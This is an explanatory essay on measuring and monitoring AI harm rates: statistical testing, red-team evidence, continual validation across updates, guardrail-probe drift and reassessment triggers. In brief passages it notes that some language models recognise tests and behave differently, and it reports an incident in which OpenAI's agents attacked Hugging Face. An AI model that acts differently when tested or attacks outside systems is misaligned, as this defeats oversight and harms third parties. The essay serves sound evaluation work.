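Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose engineers removed faults during testing. After 40 failures and 6,380 time units of testing, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units of testing, it was 1,054. Reliability grew less than fourfold while testing time grew almost twelvefold, because frequent faults show up first and each later fix removes a rarer one.

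Kaur (2026) reaches a similar limit for AI benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by asking how far a clean result can shift the odds. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has halved a harm rate. If the old rate was 1%, 138 clean replies double the odds that the update halved the rate rather than left it unchanged. If the old rate was below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean replies are too few to double those odds.

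Other methods try to estimate the rates of rare failures from fewer replies. Plain sampling needs about 100 failures to estimate a rate within roughly 10%, which takes about 100 million replies if the rate is one in a million. *SCARCE* (2026) instead breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. If each step has a one in ten chance, six steps reach one in a million, so the sample needed grows with the number of steps. The steps are hard to define for a language model because there is no natural scale for how close a harmless reply came to being harmful, so the method has to learn one from data. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a failure more common, measures its rate, and works back to the rate in normal conditions. Both methods replace some of the counting with an assumption about how the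 artificial setting relates to the real one.

One skilled attack can also provide as much evidence as many ordinary prompts. In an invented example of Kaur's, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean replies on an ordinary benchmark for a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both, its failure would be no evidence of safety. Nobody has good estimates of these two success rates for real campaigns, so the developer cannot yet calculate how much evidence a failed attack provides.

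### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations so far treat replies as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how badly that can mislead. They use a model with two numbers, the failure rate *x* and the chance *λ* that one failure follows another (a different *λ* from the size of the bet). The probability of *n* successes in a row is

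$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

In Wald's test, a version with the bad rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 3.8% chance of producing the 3,270 clean replies needed for approval if its replies are independent. If *λ* is 0.9 instead, harmful replies come in runs of ten on average. A run then begins only about once in 10,000 replies, so the same version has a 72% chance of producing 3,270 clean replies. Runs like these could occur if testers work through one topic at a time and the version fails on a single topic.

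Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that failures cluster. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, confidence in the system first rises with each clean test, then levels off, and eventually falls towards zero. This is because, after a very long clean run, the assessor must seriously consider that the tests were too easy or that the judge was missing failures. The worst case is extreme, since it assumes that if failures cluster, every test after the first failure also fails. A developer who can rule that out should not expect confidence to collapse, but even the moderate clustering in the example above invalidates the test's error rate.

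The developer does not need full independence. *agent-risk* (2026) applies a sequential test to AI agents after a change. It bounds the chance of wrongly approving a bad agent, provided each of that agent's episodes has at least the unacceptable chance of harm, whatever happened in earlier ones. The version with clustered failures does not meet this condition, because after a clean reply its chance of harm is only 1 in 10,000. Drawing prompts in random order helps, as does counting whole sessions instead of replies when one session can contain many related failures, but neither proves that the condition holds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for AI agents depend on assumptions that the audits do not test.

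### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to predict harms that have not occurred in any test. Two prompts that both drew harmless replies can differ greatly in how likely they were to draw a harmful one, and counting harmful replies doesn't capture that difference. Like Angell and colleagues, they therefore measure the chance that a single query with a given prompt draws a harmful reply, which they call the elicitation probability. They then study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts.

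Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. For the most dangerous prompts, they assume that

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where *C* and *k* are positive constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, and holds if the tail of the distribution has a particular common shape, named after Emil Gumbel.

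For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the negative logarithm by two thirds. Extending that pattern gives 6.1 and 4.1, which correspond to forecasts of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, although a test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly have found nothing.

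To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to extract instructions. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. For most of this work, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model. This takes much less computation than sampling replies but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

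Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was 75% accurate at predicting whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

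A developer can use such a forecast as a warning even when the version will be gone before 3 million replies have been judged. It is weaker grounds for approval because it has no upper bound. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among future improvements and note that a fit to ten prompts is sensitive to chance. They also assume that the test prompts and later ones come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails when usage changes. The largest deployments in their experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular chatbot answers far more than a million requests.

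### Reasons to stop

A developer can stop measuring once the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. A regulator who needs to know whether harm occurs in about 0.03% or 0.3% of replies can stop long before one who wants to detect a rise from 0.03% to 0.045%. The statistical method must account for any checks of the results made along the way.

Testing can also end while the estimate is still rough, if no likely result would change the decision. Suppose the developer planned to judge 100,000 replies and approve the version if at most 47 were harmful, which puts the 95% upper bound on the harmful rate just below 0.06%. After 80,000 replies, the developer has found 20 harmful ones. The version will now fail only if the last 20,000 contain at least 28 more. Even at a true rate of 0.06%, the expected number is 12, and the chance of 28 or more is below one in 10,000. Judging the remaining replies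 would make the estimate more precise but would almost certainly not change the decision.

Sometimes this reason applies before a test begins. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and two possible harm rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. If the developer thinks the two rates equally likely, finding no harmful replies lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 43%, and finding one raises it to about 61%. Two or more harmful replies would occur less than 10% of the time under either rate. A developer who would release the version at both 43% and 61% has little reason to run the test to decide on release.

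One severe failure can be enough to stop measuring. If the developer's rule is that no version may give working instructions for a nerve agent, a single confirmed case shows that the version breaks the rule, and more replies would only show how often it happens. The developer should first confirm that the judge was right about that case, because the decision rests on one verdict. Kaur separates whether a system can produce a harmful output from how often it does. A reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that the system can produce it, while a clean benchmark is almost no evidence that it can't.

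However, stopping a test at the first harmful reply and reporting one divided by the number of replies gives a rate that is too high on average. If the true rate is 0.03%, the average reported rate would be 0.24%, eight times the true rate, because an early failure produces a very high estimate.

Finally, counting may stop because the developer withdraws the version. If the withdrawal was scheduled in advance, the results did not affect when counting stopped, so the ordinary confidence interval is still valid for the sample collected by then. If the developer withdrew the version because harmful replies had started to appear, the measured rate will tend to be too high. A confidence sequence remains valid in both cases. Testing can continue on the saved weights if someone still has to decide, for example, whether to bring the version back or how much harm it did.

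## When an update calls for new measurement

A developer who has finished testing Version 2 will soon have to decide about Version 3. Testing every version in full is expensive. It is also less safe than it looks, because a test that is strict enough for one version will eventually pass a bad one if the developer uses it on enough versions.

### Why the same test eventually passes a bad version

Suppose the developer tests each new version on fresh prompts and approves it if the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is within the limit. A version whose true rate is just over the limit passes about 5% of the time. If every version were bad in this way, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of *G* versions passed would be

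$$1-(1-0.05)^G.$$

This is 51% after 14 updates and 93% after 52 (a year of weekly updates). *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses the formula to show that a fixed confidence level gives no lasting protection.

Few developers produce only bad versions. If one version in ten is bad, the chance of wrongly approving one falls to 0.5% per update, and a bad version has probably passed after about 139 updates. At Cursor's fastest pace, 139 updates take about a month.

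Whether this matters depends on the harm. A version that is slightly too rude and disappears after five hours does little damage, so the developer may be satisfied if most bad versions fail the test. A version that explains how to make a nerve agent could do irreversible damage in the same five hours. For such harms, the developer needs to limit the chance that any bad version ever passes.

### Continual validation

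Sun and colleagues propose a method for this called continual validation. They designed it for AI analysts, programs that use a language model to analyse data and reach a decision, such as whether a company should launch a new product feature. They want to control false positives, where the analyst reports an effect that does not exist. A harm rate could replace the false-positive rate, because the method needs only a valid upper bound on the risk in question.

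The developer first lists scenarios in which the error could occur and sets an error budget *δ*. This is the highest acceptable probability of ever deploying a version that exceeds the limit in a tested scenario. Every proposed update then goes through the same steps:

1. The developer freezes the new version, including its model, prompts, tools and code.
2. If the version uses information that the listed scenarios do not vary, the developer adds scenarios that do.
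3. The developer fixes the number of test cases and generates new ones for every scenario.
4. The new version analyses these cases, and so does a reference analysis, a standard procedure whose error rate has a known bound.
5. The developer calculates an upper bound on the new version's error rate in each scenario.
6. The new version replaces the current one only if every bound is within the limit.

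The bounds become stricter with each update. Apart from a small part of the budget that Sun and colleagues reserve for checking the reference analysis, the error allowed for update number *r* is

$$\delta_r=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}.$$

The shares shrink like those for repeated looks at a single version in the previous section, so their total never exceeds *δ*. The 52nd update gets only about 0.02% of the budget.

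Sun and colleagues prove that the chance of ever deploying a version that exceeds the limit in a tested scenario is then at most *δ*. A version that exceeds the limit in some scenario can pass only if its upper bound there is too low. Because the developer generates the test cases after freezing the version, the probability of this is at most *δ<sub>r</sub>*, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The probability of making at least one such mistake over all rounds is at most the sum of these probabilities. The proof does not require the updates to be independent, so the developer can base each one on earlier results or let the AI system propose its own.

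Adding scenarios does not use up the error budget, because a version has to pass all of them. But it requires more test cases and gives a good version more chances to fail. Rejected versions do use up the budget, so a developer who submits ten variants before one passes has used ten rounds.

The reference analysis can greatly reduce testing. Both systems analyse the same cases, so the developer can start from the known bound for the reference and count only the errors that the new version adds or removes. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, the limit was 4.52% and the reference had an error rate of at most 3%. By their formulas, about 490 cases per scenario are enough to approve a first update that adds no errors. If the update had the same error rate but made its errors on different cases, it would require more than 10,000. An old version of a chatbot could serve as a reference, but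 the developer would first have to measure its harm rate.

### Two experiments with changing analysts

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two AI analysts. One uses a study of healthy volunteers to decide whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as an existing product. The other uses a 14-day experiment to decide whether an online shop should launch a new feature. In both cases the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one change in each of ten rounds, aiming to detect more real effects. Sun and colleagues ran this process 20 times under each of five rules for deploying the changes.

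| Rule for deploying an update | Drug-study runs that deployed a version with over 5% false positives | Online-shop runs that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy every update | 100% | 60% |
| Deploy it if it detects more real effects | 100% | 95% |
| Deploy it if it passes a fixed set of test cases | 20% | 0% |
| Choose only from settings tested in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

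The most dangerous rule was to deploy any update that seemed to improve performance. In one online-shop run, this rule led to a version with a false-positive rate of 81.7%.

Choosing from settings tested in advance was safe but kept the analysts from improving much. Sun and colleagues compared each analyst's power, or chance of detecting a real effect, with that of an ideal rule based on each update's true error rate and power. The analysts limited to tested settings reached 52% of the ideal power in the drug studies and 80% in the shop, compared with 82% and 96% under continual validation. The fixed test set did slightly better than continual validation in the shop, at 98%, because every seriously harmful update there happened to fail in scenarios the set covered.

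In one shop run, Claude proposed checking the sales data every day and launching as soon as the result looked good. This raised the false-positive rate to about 17%, and the validator rejected it. Claude then proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the threshold for the last day. A version of this rule passed.

Twenty runs without a bad version are too few to confirm that the risk is within the 0.5% budget used in these experiments. If one run in ten deployed a bad version, 20 clean runs would still occur 12% of the time. The guarantee therefore depends on the proof, and the experiments mainly show that the method could be improved.

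### What a shrinking budget costs

In both experiments, fixed code made the final decisions, so Sun and colleagues could test many cases without running the language model. A chatbot developer has to collect and judge a reply for every case. Suppose the limit is one harmful reply in 1,000, the total budget is 5%, and a version passes only if none of its test replies is harmful. The number of replies needed for update *r* is

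$$n_r=\frac{\ln(1/\delta_r)}{-\ln(0.999)}.$$

| Version | Harmless replies needed |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3,500 |
| 2nd | 4,900 |
| 10th | 8,100 |
| 52nd | 11,400 |
| 1,000th | 17,300 |

A fixed 95% confidence level would require about 3,000 replies per version, or about 156,000 over 52 versions. The shrinking budget raises that total to about 494,000. Sun and colleagues divide each round's allowance between two ways of calculating the bound, which would add about 700 replies per version. If the developer plans exactly 52 updates, dividing the budget equally reduces the total to about 361,000, but any further updates would need a new budget.

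The test also rejects good versions more often as it gets longer, which is a larger problem. A version with a true harm rate of one in 10,000 has a 70% chance of giving 3,500 harmless replies in a row, but only a 32% chance of giving 11,400. For the fifty-second version, the developer could instead judge about 18,500 replies and allow up to three harmful ones. With the same error allowance, the good version would then pass 88% of the time. A sequential test could end some of these tests early, as long as its error probability is also within that round's allowance.

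The number of harmless replies needed grows slowly with the number of updates but quickly as the limit becomes stricter. For a limit of one in a million, the first version needs 3.5 million and the fifty-second needs 11.4 million.

### Scenarios outside the list

The guarantee covers only the scenarios on the developer's list. Sun and colleagues checked the drug-study versions in 690 other scenarios and found false-positive rates above 5% in at most 24 of them, with a maximum of 5.8%. In all of those exceptions, volunteers dropped out for reasons connected to their measured responses.

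This is a good result for drug studies, which differ mainly in known ways such as the number of volunteers and how many drop out. Requests to a chatbot differ in many more ways, and nobody can list them all. If the scenarios contain only English requests, the theorem doesn't cover Portuguese ones. A developer can partly solve this by treating a random sample of recent traffic as one scenario, which extends the guarantee to the average harm rate in that traffic. But a rare kind of request can still have a high harm rate when the average is low.

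The proof also assumes that a version cannot tell test cases from real ones. That is reasonable for a program that analyses realistic simulated data, but some language models recognize tests and change their behaviour. The error budget does not protect against this, because a test can be misleading in the same way for every version.

### Reusing the same test

Continual validation requires new test cases for every version. Developers often reuse the same ones, which makes the score less informative. Suppose Version 1 gives harmful replies to 20 of 1,000 test prompts, and the developer trains Version 2 on those 20 until it handles them safely. If the training fixes only half of the similar failures on other prompts, Version 2 has a harm rate of 0% on the test but 1% on new prompts of the same kind.

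A developer can fit a system to a test without training on its prompts, by trying many small changes and keeping the ones that improve the score. Sun and colleagues give an extreme example in which a version copies the reference analysis on every stored case and reports an effect on all other data. It passes the test but has a false-positive rate of 100% in use.

Overfitting is still possible with new cases if they always come from the same scenarios. The standard drug-study scenarios had 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. Some of Claude's proposals left the analysis unchanged at those sizes but raised the error rate at others, such as 30 or 42. When Sun and colleagues drew some of the scenarios at random, continual validation rejected twelve updates that raised the error rate at nonstandard sizes. The analysts still reached 79% of the ideal power.

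*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) recommends choosing what to keep out of development according to the claim being made. If testers generate prompts from templates, a new prompt from a familiar template differs little from earlier ones. A developer who wants to claim that a model is safe on new kinds of prompt should therefore keep whole templates out of development.

When new cases are scarce, a developer can limit what each test reveals. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a method called the reusable holdout, which lets analysts use one hidden dataset many times. If a result from the analysts' own data roughly matches the result from the hidden data, the method just confirms it. Otherwise, it gives the hidden result with random noise added. Each answer therefore reveals little about individual cases. For a harm rate of 0.03%, the noise would probably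 be larger than the rate unless the hidden dataset were very large.

### Decline through small steps

Some developers check only whether each new version is about as good as the last. Small declines can then add up, a problem medical statisticians know from trials that accept a new drug if it is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial, successive drugs can get worse until one is no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this bio-creep. In 2021, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied it in machine-learning software for medical devices.

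Suppose a developer accepts any version whose harm rate is at most 10% higher than its predecessor's. In the worst case, a rate of 0.03% grows to 0.078% after ten updates and to 4.3% after 52. No single comparison would reveal the increase, since reliably detecting even a 50% rise from 0.03% takes roughly 200,000 replies per version. Even if every update has an independent 99% chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that none of 52 updates makes things worse is only 59%.

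The solution is to compare new versions with a fixed reference. Sun and colleagues compare every update with the same reference analysis partly for this reason. A chatbot developer can keep Version 1's weights and run them alongside each new version on current requests. If Version 8's rate of harmful replies is 10% higher than Version 7's but double Version 1's, detecting the difference from Version 1 takes far fewer replies. A fixed upper limit on the rate also stops the decline eventually, but a limit of 0.06% would still allow the rate to double from Version 1's 0.03%.

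### Which evidence an update reopens

An update rarely makes all the earlier evidence useless. Reynolds treats the path from a test result to a decision as a chain of separate inferences. The evaluator describes the start and end of each inference by the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. After an update, the evaluator needs to re-examine only the inferences whose system, conditions or assumptions the update changed. The table applies this to a chatbot.

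| What changed | What needs new evidence | What the developer can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Harm rates and the judge's error rates on the new replies | The definition of harm, the scoring instructions and a recent sample of requests |
| A filter that can only block replies | Which replies the filter blocks and how users react | The model's unfiltered replies and the verdicts on them |
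| The judge | The verdicts | The requests and the replies |
| The mix of users | How often each kind of request arrives, and the harm rate on new kinds | The harm rates on kinds of request that have not changed |

Reynolds gives the example of an invented law firm that uses an AI tool to draft research memos, which its lawyers then check. In a test of 200 requests about whether termination clauses are enforceable, one checked memo still had a serious defect. The 95% upper bound on the rate of serious defects is 2.35%, within the firm's limit of 3%, so the evidence supports using the tool for such requests. The approval lasts until the firm changes the model, the legal database, the prompt, the kind of request, the office or the checking procedure, or until something goes wrong. After a change of model, the firm can reuse its rule for selecting requests, the lists of legal authorities that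 its lawyers prepared, and its scoring method, but it has to collect and check new memos.

This works only if the firm knows when the model has changed. If the provider won't keep a version available or say what it has changed, Reynolds would limit the approval or attach conditions. He accepts that models may sometimes change too quickly for a particular use to be practical.

Some updates require no new measurement. Sun and colleagues show that if an analyst can follow only a fixed set of procedures, the developer can test the worst case, in which the analyst reports an effect whenever any of the procedures would. The result covers every model that chooses among those procedures. Similarly, suppose a customer-service chatbot can reply only with one of 50 approved answers. For each request in a sample, testers can check whether any of the 50 would be harmful. The share of requests with at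 least one harmful answer is an upper bound on the harm rate of any model that selects the answers, so the developer can replace the model without a new test.

### Cheap checks after an update

An update can also change how well a safeguard works even if the safeguard stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied guardrail probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag a prompt when its score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold so that a probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later one, such as its next release, without changing the probe or threshold.

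In 11 of the 18 main comparisons, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The one large decrease was between two releases of the model Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74% before the update to 37% afterwards.

AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, did not reveal any of this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it changed by at most 0.0058 in these comparisons. If an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount, the order of the prompts and therefore AUROC stay the same, but more prompts reach the threshold.

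Shire and Kim tested a check that needs no newly labelled data. The developer saves the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the update then raises the mean by half a standard deviation, about 3.4% of the scores reach the old threshold. The check flags the update when the estimated share of harmless prompts reaching the threshold has at least doubled or halved.

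In the first group of updates, the check flagged 92% of the cases where the true share had changed that much and correctly left 90% of the others unflagged. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the changed cases. Using the saved prompts to set a new threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine main comparisons in that group.

This makes the check useful for deciding which updates to examine more closely, but it cannot replace a full test. It only shows how the probe treats harmless prompts, so the developer still has to test known harmful prompts to find out how many get through after the update.

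### Watching live traffic

Usage can change without any update, so the developer also needs a way to notice when old measurements no longer represent current usage. Since the 1920s, factories have used Shewhart's control charts to detect similar changes in production. A control chart plots a measurement taken at regular intervals, with a centre line at its usual value and limits three standard deviations above and below. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause.

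Suppose the developer judges 100,000 randomly chosen replies each week and finds an average of 30 harmful. If the harmful replies occur independently, the standard deviation of the count is about √30, or 5.5, and the chart's limits are about 14 and 46. If the harm rate doesn't change, a count falls outside these limits about once in 350 weeks. The chart takes two or three weeks on average to detect a rise of half in the harm rate, and about 22 weeks to detect a rise of a fifth.

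A cumulative sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects small changes sooner. In this example, the developer would subtract 33 from each week's count and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. At the usual rate, the total tends to fall by 3 a week and so stays near zero. If the rate rises by a fifth, the average count is 36, and the total tends to rise by 3 a week. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches 23, it detects this rise after about eight weeks on average, and false alarms of an increase are about as rare as on the ordinary chart.

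These limits assume independent replies and a harm rate that doesn't change, but ChatGPT's harm rates varied considerably even within one release. A developer with similar traffic would get constant false alarms and should set the limits from the variation seen in past weeks. If the developer moves the centre line to the latest rate after every update, the chart can hide the same gradual worsening as comparing each version only with the one before. The developer can avoid this by also marking the highest acceptable rate on the chart and never moving it.

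Charting the requests often takes less work than charting the replies. Suppose 1% of requests are usually risky and the developer classifies 10,000 requests a week. The usual count is 100, with control limits of about 70 and 130. If the share of risky requests rises to 3%, the next count will be about 300. The developer can then estimate the new overall harm rate from the new mix and the harm rates already measured for risky and ordinary requests, without judging any new replies, as long as the risky requests have not become riskier.

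OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find a possible problem in a model's activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

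A chart shows a rise only after users have received the extra harmful replies. Reynolds therefore argues that monitoring should not replace testing before release when mistakes could be serious. A developer could reasonably rely more on monitoring for common, minor harms.

### What triggers a reassessment in practice

Official rules can combine scheduled reviews with revisions required after specific changes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, involves reports on the safety of the most capable models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary news report, OpenAI's commitments under the EU rules require it to consider at least every six months whether to update these reports. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's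 capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

The six-month rule alone would be too slow for models that change often. A developer that updates its model twice a month could release twelve versions between reviews. The trigger based on changes to the model therefore matters more, but it requires someone to notice that a capability or risk has changed. This is easier if the developer runs at least a short test after every update.

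Under the FDA's change plans for medical devices, every planned change is tested, while a change outside the plan may need a new application. This suits a device whose maker can predict its updates, such as a scanner that will be retrained on images from more hospitals. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose next update may add an ability nobody planned. Sun and colleagues suggest continual validation as a statistical basis for such plans. It would add a limit on the chance of ever approving a bad version, which separate tests at a fixed confidence level do not provide.

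OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) links the company's main safety reviews to access. A model needs one review before it moves from research in closed environments to use by employees, and another before release to the public. This is a sensible trigger for a new model, because the same harm rate causes more harm when more people use the model. On its own, though, this trigger would not require a review when a retrained model replaces one that the public already uses.

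OpenAI has other rules and proposals that apply between these stages. In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that OpenAI had added evaluations it could run more frequently because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards the behaviour developers want) on a frontier model. This would move the trigger to before the new version exists.

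New evidence can also prompt a reassessment. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI first did smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. OpenAI had not completed a new version, but the incident had cast doubt on the assumptions behind its earlier evidence.

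The EU and FDA triggers apply when a product changes, while OpenAI's stage reviews apply when there is a change in who can use it. A developer who makes frequent updates needs both, plus a chart or similar monitoring to catch unplanned changes.

### When to retire a test

Even a well-designed test eventually stops being useful. One sign is that a model does much better on the old test than on new prompts written in the same way. Suppose Version 5 gives no harmful replies to the 1,000 original prompts but gives ten harmful replies to 1,000 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard for it, the chance of all ten failures falling in the new set would be about 1 in 1,000. The developer has probably fitted the model to the original prompts and should stop using them to estimate a rate.

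Another sign is that every recent version gets the same score. If a test has 500 prompts and no version fails any of them, the upper bound on each version's harm rate is about 0.6%, and the test can't show whether one version's rate is half another's. A test also loses its value when models start to recognize it or when users stop sending the kind of request it contains. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concludes that the company has to keep making its tests more realistic as models improve, and keep checking whether the results still match behaviour in real use.

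A retired test can still show whether an old fault has returned, as OpenAI's fixed tests of known failures do. A new failure on such a test is a clear warning even if the developer has used the test for years, but a pass is little evidence about the harm rate on new prompts.

Before replacing a test, the developer should run both the old and new tests on several versions of the system. If it runs both only on Version 5 and finds harm rates of 1% on the old test and 3% on the new one, it cannot assume that Version 1's rate would also triple, because Version 1 may have failed on different kinds of prompts. If the developer has kept Version 1's weights, it can run the new test on that version too and continue the record of harm rates on a single scale.

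Fresh tests are easiest to get for ordinary chat, because users supply new conversations every day. For dangerous biology or hacking, experts may need weeks to write a good set of tasks. A developer with ten such sets could use one per release and keep the rest hidden until they are needed. With a release every two weeks, the ten sets would last 20 weeks, and experts would have to write a new set every two weeks to keep up.
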